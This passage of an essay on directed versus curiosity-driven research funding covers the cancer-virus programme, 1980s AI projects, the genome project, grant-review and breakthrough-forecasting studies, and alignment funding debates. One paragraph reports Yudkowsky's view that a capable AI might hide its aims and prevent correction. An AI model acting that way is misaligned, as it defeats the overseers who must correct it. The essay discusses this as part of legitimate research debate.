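The institute's largest directed effort had begun before Nixon's speech. From 1964, the institute spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars over 15 years on research into cancer viruses, aiming to develop a vaccine, according to MIT News. That was more than the Human Genome Project later cost. Peyton Rous had shown in 1911 that a virus could cause tumours in chickens, and researchers in the 1950s found several viruses that caused leukaemia in mice, but there was much less evidence that viruses caused cancer in people.

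Robin Scheffler, a historian who wrote a book about the programme, told the Cancer History Project that he had looked for a discovery or scientific consensus that justified spending so much, but couldn't find one. The programme's leaders argued that cancer killed too many people for them to wait for agreement. They also had a precedent in the polio vaccine, which a charity's campaign had produced much sooner than most experts predicted. They therefore prepared for every stage at once, from discovering a virus to mass-producing a vaccine.

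Carl Baker, who led the programme, describes its planning method, which the institute called the "Convergence Technique", in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. Staff set out the steps towards the goal and then used contracts to commission specific work. Previously, they had relied on grants for projects that researchers proposed. Contracts suited at least one serious problem, which was that many laboratories were working with mislabelled or contaminated cells. The programme responded by paying for standard cell lines, virus samples and antibodies that researchers couldn't otherwise obtain.

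The search did not produce the vaccine its planners wanted, but it changed cancer research. In 1969 Robert Huebner, one of the programme's leaders, and George Todaro proposed that normal cells carry dormant cancer genes inherited from ancient viral infections. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues found nearly the reverse, that the cancer gene in Rous's chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* credits this line of work with laying the groundwork for a genetic theory of cancer, and it won Bishop and Varmus a Nobel Prize in 1989. The programme's tools and trained virologists also helped researchers identify HIV in the 1980s.

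Baker had an obvious interest in defending the programme. Scheffler had less of one, and he also thinks the links between these viruses and cancer genetics would probably have taken much longer to find without it. Neither can say what the same billions would have produced through open grants. Still, a directed programme with a doubtful premise contributed to a breakthrough nobody had planned, perhaps partly because its managers gave researchers some freedom. One scientist recalls in *Steve Oroszlan* that Huebner supported his group's work even when it seemed outside Huebner's own interests. When the group surveyed cancer patients for one family of viruses and found nothing, it moved on to another family.

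The programme's premise was also less wrong than it seemed when the programme ended. In 1978 the institute asked a panel of eminent scientists to assess progress, and two Nobel laureates argued about hepatitis B, a virus that researchers had begun to link to liver cancer. Baruch Blumberg thought a vaccine could prevent the cancer even if nobody understood the mechanism. David Baltimore replied that preventing every case in Africa would not meet their mandate to deal with cancer at home. Such a vaccine was almost exactly what the programme had been looking for, but experts in the room did not count it as a success. The hepatitis B vaccine, which came from other research, became one of the world's most useful measures against cancer.

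### Two attempts to plan artificial intelligence

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could converse, translate and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. Its planners chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They wanted machines with many processors that could draw between 100 million and a billion such inferences a second, at least a thousand times more than existing computers.

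By 1992 the engineers had built machines with up to 512 processors and, by their own figures, had reached the lower end of the speed target. But the machines could not hold a conversation, and companies had little use for them. Ordinary chips had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic lost most of its advantage, and the ministry gave the software away. The project did train many Japanese computer scientists. It also alarmed foreign governments enough that Britain and the European Community set up their own large computing programmes.

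In the United States, DARPA promoted its Strategic Computing programme to Congress partly as an answer to Japan. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman published a history of the programme in 2002. DARPA promised a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. These three applications were supposed to create demand for better AI software, which would require faster computers and new chips. In its plan, DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need software able to apply about 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100.

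The layers never fitted together as planned. The vehicle's builders had demonstrations to prepare, so they couldn't wait for computers that other contractors were still designing. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour in good conditions, but it had trouble with shadows and changes in the light. DARPA ended the project soon afterwards and moved its money towards faster computing in general. The programme advanced speech recognition and parallel computers but came nowhere near general machine intelligence.

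Both programmes relied mainly on hand-written rules. Comparatively little of the money went to the approach that eventually succeeded, training large neural networks on data. The training algorithm behind that approach became popular only after 1986, well into both programmes. In the late 1980s Carnegie Mellon University, one of DARPA's grantees, built a small neural network that learned to steer a van from a human driver's example. A manager who noticed it could reasonably have dismissed it as a curiosity, because computers were then far too slow for anyone to see what larger networks could do.

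### The genome and its finish line

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, biologists had been able to read DNA for 13 years. They knew the human genome had about three billion letters and that reading each one cost several dollars, far too much for the $3 billion budget. The planners aimed to cut the price to 50 cents a letter. Meanwhile, they planned to map the human chromosomes and practise on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a worm.

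Everyone involved in the Human Genome Project could count the DNA letters sequenced, measure the error rate and compare prices. The funders could therefore see which centres worked well, and late in the project they concentrated the money in a few large ones. Competition from a private company, Celera, also sped up the work from 1998. The project's leaders announced its completion in April 2003, more than two years early and within budget.

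The project counted the sequence as finished with about 8% of the genome still unread, and another consortium completed it in 2022. Many biologists had expected about 100,000 human genes, but there turned out to be little more than 20,000. Treatments arrived much more slowly than politicians had suggested when they celebrated the first draft. The project could plan the sequencing because the bases to be read could be counted, but nobody had a comparable plan for working out what the sequence meant.

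### Does direction work only when the science is known?

A common explanation for this mixed record is that direction works when the science is known and only the engineering remains. Craig Thompson, then head of the cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering, uses it in the centre's *Mission Possible?* to explain why scientists resist the idea of a cancer "moonshot". NASA already had the physics it needed when it planned the Apollo missions, he says, whereas cancer researchers still lack some of the basic science. The cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman had compared the 1971 effort to landing on the moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity", according to Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push*.

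Willis applies the rule more widely, including to the failed drive for a commercial fusion plant by the mid-1990s and the American plan for Alzheimer's disease. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Institute for High-Reward Research*, the government promised in 2012 to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by 2025. In about October 2024, when neither goal was close, it changed the web page, where the stated aim is now to "address" dementia through 2035.

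The genome project and the search for a cancer cure fit the rule well. The Manhattan Project fits it if we count from 1942, but less well if we count from 1939, when physicists knew about fission but doubted that a bomb was possible. Even in 1942 they lacked facts that later forced a redesign. Science can be partly known, and the government handled this sensibly by starting with small sums and committing large ones as the main doubts cleared.

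According to Scheffler, scientists in the 1940s disagreed about how feasible a polio vaccine was and whether they could grow the virus outside living hosts. A directed campaign to develop a vaccine succeeded anyway. The charity behind it also funded basic research, including the work that showed in 1949 that the virus would grow in ordinary tissue cultures. A directed programme can evidently succeed despite a gap in the science if it funds the missing research and that research succeeds.

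The Fifth Generation project is harder to fit to the rule. Its engineers understood logic programming and built roughly the machines they had planned, but they didn't know whether fast logical inference would produce intelligence. A defender of the rule can correctly say that the relevant science was therefore missing, but many experts in 1982 didn't think it was. If people decide whether the science was "known" only after they see how a programme turned out, the rule can never be wrong, and a funder can't use it.

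A more useful test would rely on evidence available before the programme starts. Specialists should be able to predict, with numbers, what will happen when they scale up the method, and to measure progress in a unit that clearly leads to the goal. The bomb programme could measure kilograms of uranium, and the genome project could count the letters sequenced and track the price of each. Strategic Computing's managers could measure a vehicle's speed in kilometres an hour just as easily, but a vehicle that followed roads faster was not much closer to general intelligence.

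Even this version of the rule is based on a handful of famous programmes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, there is virtually no rigorous evidence on how top-down funding compares with funding for curiosity-driven research. The rule also covers only whether a programme meets its stated goal. It would have given funders good reason to expect no cancer cure by 1980, but it would have helped little in judging whether the virus programme was worth its cost.

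### Whether alignment is an engineering problem

Alignment researchers disagree about which kind of problem they have. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined people who want to send a rocket to the moon but have neither calculus nor a theory of gravity. Engineers in the story want to build better rockets and steer them in flight. A small group of mathematicians replies that nobody yet knows, even in principle, where to point a rocket. The story closely resembles Spiegelman's remark, and Yudkowsky concludes that alignment needs basic concepts before a large engineering effort.

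Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, made the opposite case in a December 2022 essay. He pointed out that language models already learn a lot about human intentions from text, and that training on human feedback had worked better than he expected. He also argued that judging work is usually easier than producing it. He thought researchers could improve existing methods step by step until they had a system trustworthy enough to help with further alignment research under human supervision, and that they didn't need a full theory of alignment to do this. OpenAI's Superalignment team later adopted a similar plan.

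Working without a theory has good historical support. Engineers built useful steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot began to explain their limits in 1824. They learned much from engines that failed, including some whose boilers exploded. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, placed the steam engine, Apollo and the unsolved mathematical problem P versus NP on a scale of how hard alignment might be, and was very uncertain where alignment falls on it.

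The disagreement depends heavily on whether researchers will be able to learn from failures in the same way. Leike's approach is reasonable if a badly aligned system makes mistakes that people notice and can correct. Yudkowsky expects the important failure to come when a system is capable enough to hide its aims and prevent correction, leaving no second attempt. Experience with today's chatbots can't settle this, because much more capable systems may fail in different ways. Leike's claim that judging work is easier than producing it also has limits, as Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found when they gave raters little time.

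Some parts of alignment pass the test for directed work better than others. A funder could order a shared set of models with known hidden faults, or a tool that records everything an AI agent does, and check whether it arrived. These would be equivalent to the virus programme's clean cell lines. A method for catching errors can also have a measurable target, such as the share of planted errors that non-experts find. But nobody has shown how to convert a score on today's models into a probability that a much more capable system is safe, so that part of the problem has no measurable target comparable to kilograms of uranium.

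### Calls for a Manhattan Project for alignment

Some people want to direct the whole effort anyway. The forum proposal *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* describes an institute with hundreds to thousands of full-time researchers and computing resources comparable to those of the leading companies. It would train newcomers through fellowships and hire top researchers away from making AI more capable, which might slow that work. In 2023 the policy analyst Samuel Hammond argued in Politico for a government-led project that would bring the leading AI companies together to work on safety.

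A large institute could afford experiments on frontier models, keep teams together for years and try several approaches at once, which small grants can't support. But its director might have to choose between better human feedback, the study of models' internals and new mathematics, with no agreed measure for comparing them. Groves could choose between methods of enriching uranium because all of them had to deliver the same material.

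A commenter on the forum proposal warned that the name "Manhattan Project" is closely associated with offensive military technology. That worry looked more serious in November 2024, when a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that such a programme would provoke rivals to sabotage it or race against it. A project devoted only to alignment would be less threatening, but foreign governments might not believe that it was separate from an effort to build such AI, especially if it worked in secret and held some of the world's largest computers.

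Bush's wartime office is probably a better model than the bomb project. It spread its contracts across many companies and universities, and built central laboratories where a shared problem needed them. Its budget averaged roughly $1.6 billion a year in 2022 dollars, close to the about $1.8 billion that outside funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. But it also had quick feedback that philanthropy can't buy, because the military officers who wanted radar could soon find out whether a set detected aircraft.

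## Tests of whether breakthroughs can be picked out in advance

The case against planning for breakthroughs rests on the claim that funders can't tell which proposals will lead to one. This claim is easier to test than the others, because researchers can record predictions and check whether they come true. They have tested predictions made by expert reviewers, computer models that look for patterns in citations, and AI language models.

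### What reviewers' scores predict

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test of grant reviewers. They followed more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008, and compared reviewers' scores with what each grant later produced. Grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The pattern held among applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions, so the reviewers weren't simply favoring well-known applicants.

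A year later Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had ranked in the top 20%, because the NIH now turns down most applications below that level. Among these grants, the scores were barely better than chance at separating productive grants from unproductive ones.

Both analyses can be right. A small average difference shows up clearly across 100,000 grants, even if it is little help in comparing any two of them. Whether it is large enough to help a funder depends on how often reviewers rank a future success above an ordinary proposal. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Suppose two of 40 good proposals would lead to something major, and the funder can afford ten. Choosing at random would fund 0.5 of the two on average. If scores follow bell curves, reviewers who get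 the ranking right 52% of the time would fund 0.54, and reviewers who get it right 60% of the time would fund 0.74. Reviewers with 52% accuracy are hardly worth paying, but those with 60% accuracy are worth a lot if a few results hold most of the value.

Neither analysis could include proposals the NIH rejected, because nobody knows what they would have produced. This kind of data therefore can't show whether reviewers regularly turn away the best ideas.

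### How often reviewers agree

If two reviewers disagree about a proposal's prospects, at least one of them has misjudged it. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 real NIH applications in panels that closely copied the agency's own. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing only good proposals. Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee showed in 2021 that leaving out weaker applications can reduce measured agreement to zero, even when reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range.

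The closest evidence for alignment comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference where many alignment researchers publish. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would have agreed about many even by chance. On average, each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about three-quarters if both had chosen at random. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about a similar share, 23%.

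Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited after seven years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with better scores received more citations. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This fits the NIH results fairly well, and it is discouraging for anyone looking for breakthroughs, since those are among the best papers.

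### The penalty for novelty

Reviewers might also make consistent mistakes, which would be worse than random ones because adding reviewers wouldn't cancel them out. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl tested this in a 2016 study by randomly assigning 142 medical researchers to score 150 short proposals for diabetes research. Each researcher scored about 15. To measure each proposal's novelty, the team used a computer to count the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of their flaws.

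Because reviewers were assigned at random, the lower scores for novel proposals can't be explained by those proposals happening to go to stricter reviewers. The reviewers may still have been right, since nobody carried out all 150 projects to see which succeeded. Novel projects may fail more often, in which case lower scores would be accurate on average. But a funder that ranks proposals by those scores ignores the few novel ones that would be worth far more than the rest.

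Some evidence suggests that the NIH is better at choosing innovative areas than at choosing innovative work within them. *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* reports that novel papers are more likely to be funded by the NIH, but mainly because the agency funds more work in innovative areas. It also reports that the agency's preference for work building on the newest advances weakened over time, despite special programmes for innovation. Applicants may be partly responsible, since they choose what to propose.

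### Drawing lots

If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder can use a partial lottery. In most partial lotteries, reviewers reject the proposals that aren't good enough, sometimes fund a few that they all admire, and leave the rest to a random draw. The draw doesn't penalize novelty, and reviewers don't have to argue about differences they can't detect.

New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding its Explorer Grants by lottery in 2013, after reviewers checked that proposals were workable and potentially transformative. Mengyao Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that 63% of the applicants they surveyed accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40% favoured one for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, which undercuts the common hope that lotteries save researchers' time. The British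 Academy began a lottery trial for its small grants in 2022 and later reported more applications from groups that had rarely applied before.

These trials show that funders can run lotteries and that many researchers will tolerate them. They don't yet show whether lotteries produce better or worse research, because the schemes are small and the results take years to judge. If reviewers do have some skill, a lottery will fund fewer successes on average than they would. In the example with 40 proposals, drawing lots would lose a third of the successes expected from the better reviewers' choices.

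A lottery gives a funder a fair comparison, which a panel cannot. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so a funder that follows both groups can learn what its money achieved. If reviewers also score the proposals before the draw and the funder keeps the scores sealed, it can find out whether the scores would have helped it choose projects.

### Signals in the citation record

Another approach is to watch what researchers do after the first papers appear. Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, trained a model to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite a given paper. The model ranked a paper that got such a citation above one that didn't 85% of the time, compared with 64% for ratings by experts who had assessed published papers for clinical impact.

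The model had an advantage in this comparison because it could use the paper's early citations. The team also reported 84% accuracy for predictions from two years of data, against 19% by chance, but that baseline is easy to beat. Only about a quarter of all papers from 1995 received a clinical citation within 20 years, so answering no for every paper would have been right about 75% of the time.

In *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers then looked for topics that were about to produce a breakthrough. Townson (2026) explains the method in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* The team took 17.2 million papers from PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, and linked papers that later work had cited together. They treated each group of closely linked papers as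 a topic, and Willis counts roughly 50,000 topics. The team rebuilt this map for every year from 1981 to 2017, using only papers that existed at the time, and followed each topic as it grew, split or merged with others.

Willis, who helped lead the work, says the team began with 21 breakthroughs that had won major prizes and examined what their topics had looked like beforehand. The best early sign was a high percentage of new papers. Growth, cohesion and a few unusually influential papers also helped identify the successful topics, which had absorbed other topics more often than most. Journal prestige was a poor predictor, because 135 ordinary topics had appeared, on average, in more highly cited journals than the breakthrough topics had.

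The team then searched the years 1994 to 1997 for the same pattern and found 18 topics. Willis says 17 of them led to a breakthrough, including super-resolution microscopy and the directed evolution of enzymes, which won a Nobel Prize in 2018. Picking 18 topics at random from 50,000 would almost certainly not do this well.

### Who decided what counted

By Townson's account, two of the 18 topics have not won a major award, and only one of these is a known false positive. Willis counts 17 successes, so one of them has not won a major award. It is probably the development of questionnaires to measure the quality of life of people with HIV, which she describes as an under-recognised breakthrough. The questionnaires may well be a breakthrough, but that judgement comes from members of the team that built the model.

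Prizes are a more independent test, but not fully independent. Scientists who join a fashionable topic also nominate people for prizes and sit on the committees, so a burst of interest and a later award can both reflect the same enthusiasm. The false positive, the development of the painkillers Vioxx and Celebrex, suggests that the model measures enthusiasm. Doctors celebrated both drugs in the early 2000s, but five years after Vioxx was approved, researchers linked it to serious heart problems and its manufacturer withdrew it. Willis fairly points out that a funder who relied on experts at the time would have made the same mistake.

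A high success rate among the signals also doesn't show how many breakthroughs gave no signal. Willis acknowledges that the model may miss some and that the small number of examples makes its accuracy hard to estimate. The model caught most breakthroughs if biomedicine produced 20 from topics of that period, but it missed 83 if there were 100.

A funder would have learned nothing new from some of the signals. One of the 17 successes was the sequencing of the human genome, which governments had been funding since 1990. The team has also searched 2014 to 2017, and a reply to readers in the Good Science Project's newsletter cites optical coherence tomography angiography, a scan of blood vessels in the eye, as an early success. The signal appeared in data for 2016, and the developers won a Lasker Award in 2023, but the award was for the original scanning technique, which they had published in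 1991.

### How much warning the signal gives

Accounts of this work give different lead times because they count to different events. Davis and colleagues report signals up to twelve years before the breakthrough. NIH's user page for the method, *Historical Predicted Breakthroughs*, gives a range of two to twelve years. Willis gives an average of five years before the discovery and a maximum of thirty years before a major prize. These figures are consistent if five years is the average of a range that ends at twelve, and if the thirty years include the time prize committees took to recognize the discovery.

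Her most detailed example is harder to reconcile with them. Jeffrey Friedman's team identified the gene for leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, in 1994, and three papers in 1995 showed what the hormone did. The model's signal comes from the data for 1996, after other scientists had rushed to study leptin. That is about two years after the discovery, though 14 years before Friedman won a Lasker Award for it. A five-year lead is therefore possible only if "breakthrough" means a later event, such as proof that a treatment works.

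The model can detect a topic only after a crowd of scientists has joined it, which limits its use to funders. Willis begins with Katalin Karikó, who spent years failing to win grants for the mRNA work that later earned her a Nobel Prize. The model couldn't have found her while she was working almost alone, though it might have led funders to support mRNA research sooner once others had noticed it. Shortening the recognition lag would be useful, but somebody would still have to pay for the work before the crowd arrived. A reader of the newsletter raised a related objection, that only well-funded fields have enough people to produce a burst of papers.

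The method may still extend to more practical goals. Arabi and Hutchins (2026), in *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, used similar signals to look for topics that would lead to approved drugs. Of the drugs they studied, their model flagged 80% before approval and 65% at least eight years before. But they trained it on equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful topics, and real successes are rare. A model that wrongly flagged one in ten unsuccessful topics would raise 10 false alarms among 100 failures, but about 5,000 among all 50,000 topics in biomedicine.

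### A trial of funding by forecast

Willis proposes an experiment to test whether acting on the signals helps. A funder would list all the topics that gave a signal between 2018 and 2023, probably about 30, and pick half at random. It would support those for ten years at a total cost of about $300 million a year, with managers who could recruit researchers and steer the work. After five and ten years, it would compare how many breakthroughs each half had produced and how soon.

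Choosing at random which topics to fund makes this trial far more informative than another history of successes, but 15 topics in each group is few. If 12 of the funded topics and seven of the others produced breakthroughs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. The model's record also limits what the trial could show. If 17 in 18 topics with a signal succeed anyway, about 14 of the 15 unfunded ones will, and extra money can hardly add to the total. The trial could then show only whether money brings breakthroughs sooner.

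The trial also wouldn't show whether the signal is a better guide than a panel of experts, because every topic in it would have a signal. To test that, the funder would need a third group of topics that experts had chosen without seeing the model's results.

### What AI models can foresee

Language models have read far more papers than any reviewer, and funders have begun to use them to help set priorities. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. They built a benchmark called CUSP, which asks whether an advance will happen by a given date, which of four approaches will achieve it, and when it will appear. These are the results for advances after each model's training data ended:

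| Model | Will it happen? (chance: 50%) | Which approach? (chance: 25%) | Median error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS | 52.6% | 46.6% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4 months late |

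No model did clearly better than a coin toss at predicting whether an advance would happen. Wu and colleagues report scores from 43.5% to 52.6%, a slightly wider range than in their table, and note that answering no every time would score 57%. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because their scores are corrected for any general tendency to say yes or no. The same correction would presumably lower the score for always answering no to 50%.

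The yes-or-no questions are also an odd test of foresight, because many require fine distinctions that a funder rarely needs to make. The true cases come from published papers, and many of the false ones are the same findings with a detail changed. For example, GPT-5.4 was asked whether a method would show that certain drugs strengthen opioid pain relief in mice without worsening side effects. It said no, though a paper reported this result in December 2025, and then said yes to a false, altered version. The models also did about equally badly on advances from before their training data ended, so a lack of foresight can't fully explain their poor results.

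The late dates are also partly due to the sample. The test included only advances that had happened by March 2026, which leaves out anything that took longer than expected, so even a well-judged forecast would tend to look late. A funder who expects transformative AI soon should still be careful with a model's estimate of how long something will take.

The models did much better at choosing an approach. GPT-5.4 scored 79%, but it was choosing from four options, one of which was right, and this limits what the score implies about comparing research directions. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to propose an approach instead, GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how well they matched what eventually worked, compared with 2.2 for the much older GPT-4o. Scores for specific detail rose much more, from 2.9 for GPT-4o to 6.2 for GPT-5.4. Newer models therefore write much more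 convincing proposals that match what works only slightly better, which could make a reviewer's job harder.

In a smaller comparison, people given the same background material as GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, against 52.5% for GPT-4o. They answered after the events, and although they had to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered a result. GPT-4o was also the weakest of OpenAI's commercial models in the study.

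### Newer models and narrower questions

*Reconstruction* (2026) tests more recent models by giving them the list of sources that a paper cites and having them work out the paper's idea. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about a fifth lower on papers from after January 2026 than on earlier ones, with declines in all six fields. This suggests that its scores on the earlier papers came partly from memorization. Both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro scored lowest in machine learning, the field closest to alignment.

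In other tests, the results depended heavily on what the models were asked to do. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked models to suggest ideas and checked whether later papers took them up. An older Qwen model beat both GPT-4.1 and a newer Qwen model, but its suggestions were also broader, and broad suggestions are more likely to match a later paper. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that GPT-5 graded finance and accounting papers more strictly than GPT-4o but was no better at judging originality and significance.

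Language models can forecast research success well when there is a clear score to predict. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on 11,488 pairs of research ideas with known results on standard benchmarks. The trained models could beat much larger ones at picking the higher-scoring idea. Such a model would help a funder choose between two ways of raising a benchmark score, but not decide whether the benchmark matters.

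Perhaps the most useful finding for funders is that human experts can tell which experimental outcomes they are able to predict. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. Gemini 3 Pro leads the rankings published by Scale Labs, with 25%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models stayed near 20% throughout. A funder that asks reviewers only for a score misses this information. It could also ask how confident they are and take low confidence into account.

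### Forecasting in alignment

Citation methods have little data to draw on in alignment research. The topics that Arabi and Hutchins tracked typically contain hundreds or thousands of papers, while an alignment topic may have a few dozen. Many alignment results first appear as preprints, company reports or posts on forums such as LessWrong, and PubMed covers almost none of them. According to preLights' *Can we spot scientific breakthroughs before they happen?* (2026), Willis's team has yet to add preprints to its analysis even for biomedicine. Someone could build a similar map from other databases, but alignment has no equivalent of the 21 prizewinning breakthroughs to train it on.

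A signal based on crowds might also mislead. Sparse autoencoders attracted a rush of new and influential papers in 2023 and 2024, so the model would probably have flagged them about a year before Google DeepMind's team gave them lower priority. Funding also partly determines which alignment topics draw a crowd. According to the reply to readers in the Good Science Project's newsletter, one group would find it hard to produce enough papers and citations to trigger the signal, which seems right for biomedicine. In alignment, a funder as large as Coefficient Giving could trigger it by favouring a topic, and the signal would then partly reflect its own grants.

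That leaves expert judgment, which the funder can at least test. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) reported in 2022 on more than 700 forecasts its staff made about their grants. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, so events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. But their average squared error was about 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Many forecasts were about milestones, such as whether a grantee would finish something on time.

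An alignment funder could ask its reviewers to estimate the chance of outcomes closer to what it cares about, such as at least two AI companies using a method within three years. It would need to record these forecasts for rejected proposals too, since some will get funding elsewhere. Most methods would not be adopted, so a reviewer who always said 2% would look very accurate. The funder should therefore check whether the few successes received higher forecasts than the rest. With five successes among 200 proposals, it would learn only whether its reviewers were much better than chance, and it would have to wait until 2029 for the results.

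## Comparisons of scientists funded on different terms

A funder that can't pick out the best proposals can still choose the terms of its grants, such as how long they last and how freely the recipient can change course. Economists have tried to measure the effects of these terms by comparing scientists who work under different ones. The main difficulty is that funders offer their best terms to the scientists they rate most highly. If those scientists do better work, the terms may have helped, or the funder may have picked better scientists.

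### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known comparison involves the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation that funds biologists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; final version 2011) compared 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on NIH grants. The institute's terms were close to those that Manso's theory recommends for encouraging people to explore.

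| | Standard NIH grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Three to five years | Five years, typically renewed at least once |
| What it supports | A specified project | A scientist, who can change projects |
| First renewal | As strict as later ones | Lenient |
| After a failed renewal | The money stops | Support continues for two more years |
| Feedback | Limited | Detailed, from eminent scientists |

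Strict funding terms might prevent work like Mario Capecchi's. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that his NIH funding would end if he had no strong data in time. A more cautious scientist would probably have followed the advice. The method worked, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the method in 2007.

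The institute was lenient at first. About 15% of its investigators lost their appointments at the first review and 28% at the second. Their recent output helped predict the result only at the second review. The NIH seems to do the reverse, since riskier early results lowered a grant's chance of renewal by 4% to 9.5% in a study that Franzoni and Veugelers describe.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso had no list of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's runners-up, so they drew their comparison group from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and other characteristics. They weighted each prize winner in proportion to p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance, so one with a 50% chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They dropped four investigators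 whose records were too good to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any difference in output between the groups that stays constant over time.

By this method, an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%. Papers among the most cited 5% in the life sciences rose by 55%, and papers among the most cited 1% almost doubled. The estimate for the top 1% is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from an increase of about 23% to a tripling. A simpler before-and-after comparison without the weights gives 44%. The investigators' output hardly differed from the other group's for the first three years and pulled ahead only after four or five.

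The investigators also had more failures, publishing about a third more papers that ranked lower on citations than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks, since picking rising stars should not by itself have caused more failures. But by the same method the investigators published about a quarter more papers overall, so most of the extra failures could come from writing more. Changes in what they studied are probably better evidence of exploration. The keywords on their papers were slightly newer and overlapped less with those on their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited the papers.

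Even if the appointments caused all of this, the study can't show which of their terms were responsible, because investigators received longer funding, more freedom and better feedback all at once. They also had bigger budgets, and did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, about five times as many per scientist as the comparison group, possibly because prestige brought them better students. Prestige can also attract citations, though Azoulay and colleagues point to separate research in which appointment had only a modest effect on citations to a scientist's earlier papers.

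The selection committee may also have been good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out. Adjusting for past publications cannot rule this out, because the new direction would not yet appear in them. The institute also chose from a small elite, so its terms might do less for an average scientist. A funder copying the programme would have to copy all of it, at considerable expense, because it would not know which parts it could leave out.

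### Just above and just below the line

A funding cutoff allows a fairer comparison. Suppose an agency ranks proposals and has money for 200. The 200th proposal gets a grant and the 201st does not, though reviewers thought them almost equally good. If applicants just above the line later publish clearly more than those just below it, the grant is the most likely reason. This is a natural experiment, a study that uses a rule or a historical accident to compare otherwise similar cases.

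In practice, agencies sometimes skip a proposal above the cutoff or fund one below it. Researchers correct for this by dividing the jump in output at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of funding. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of a grant by 50 percentage points and output by half a paper, they estimate that a grant produces one extra paper.

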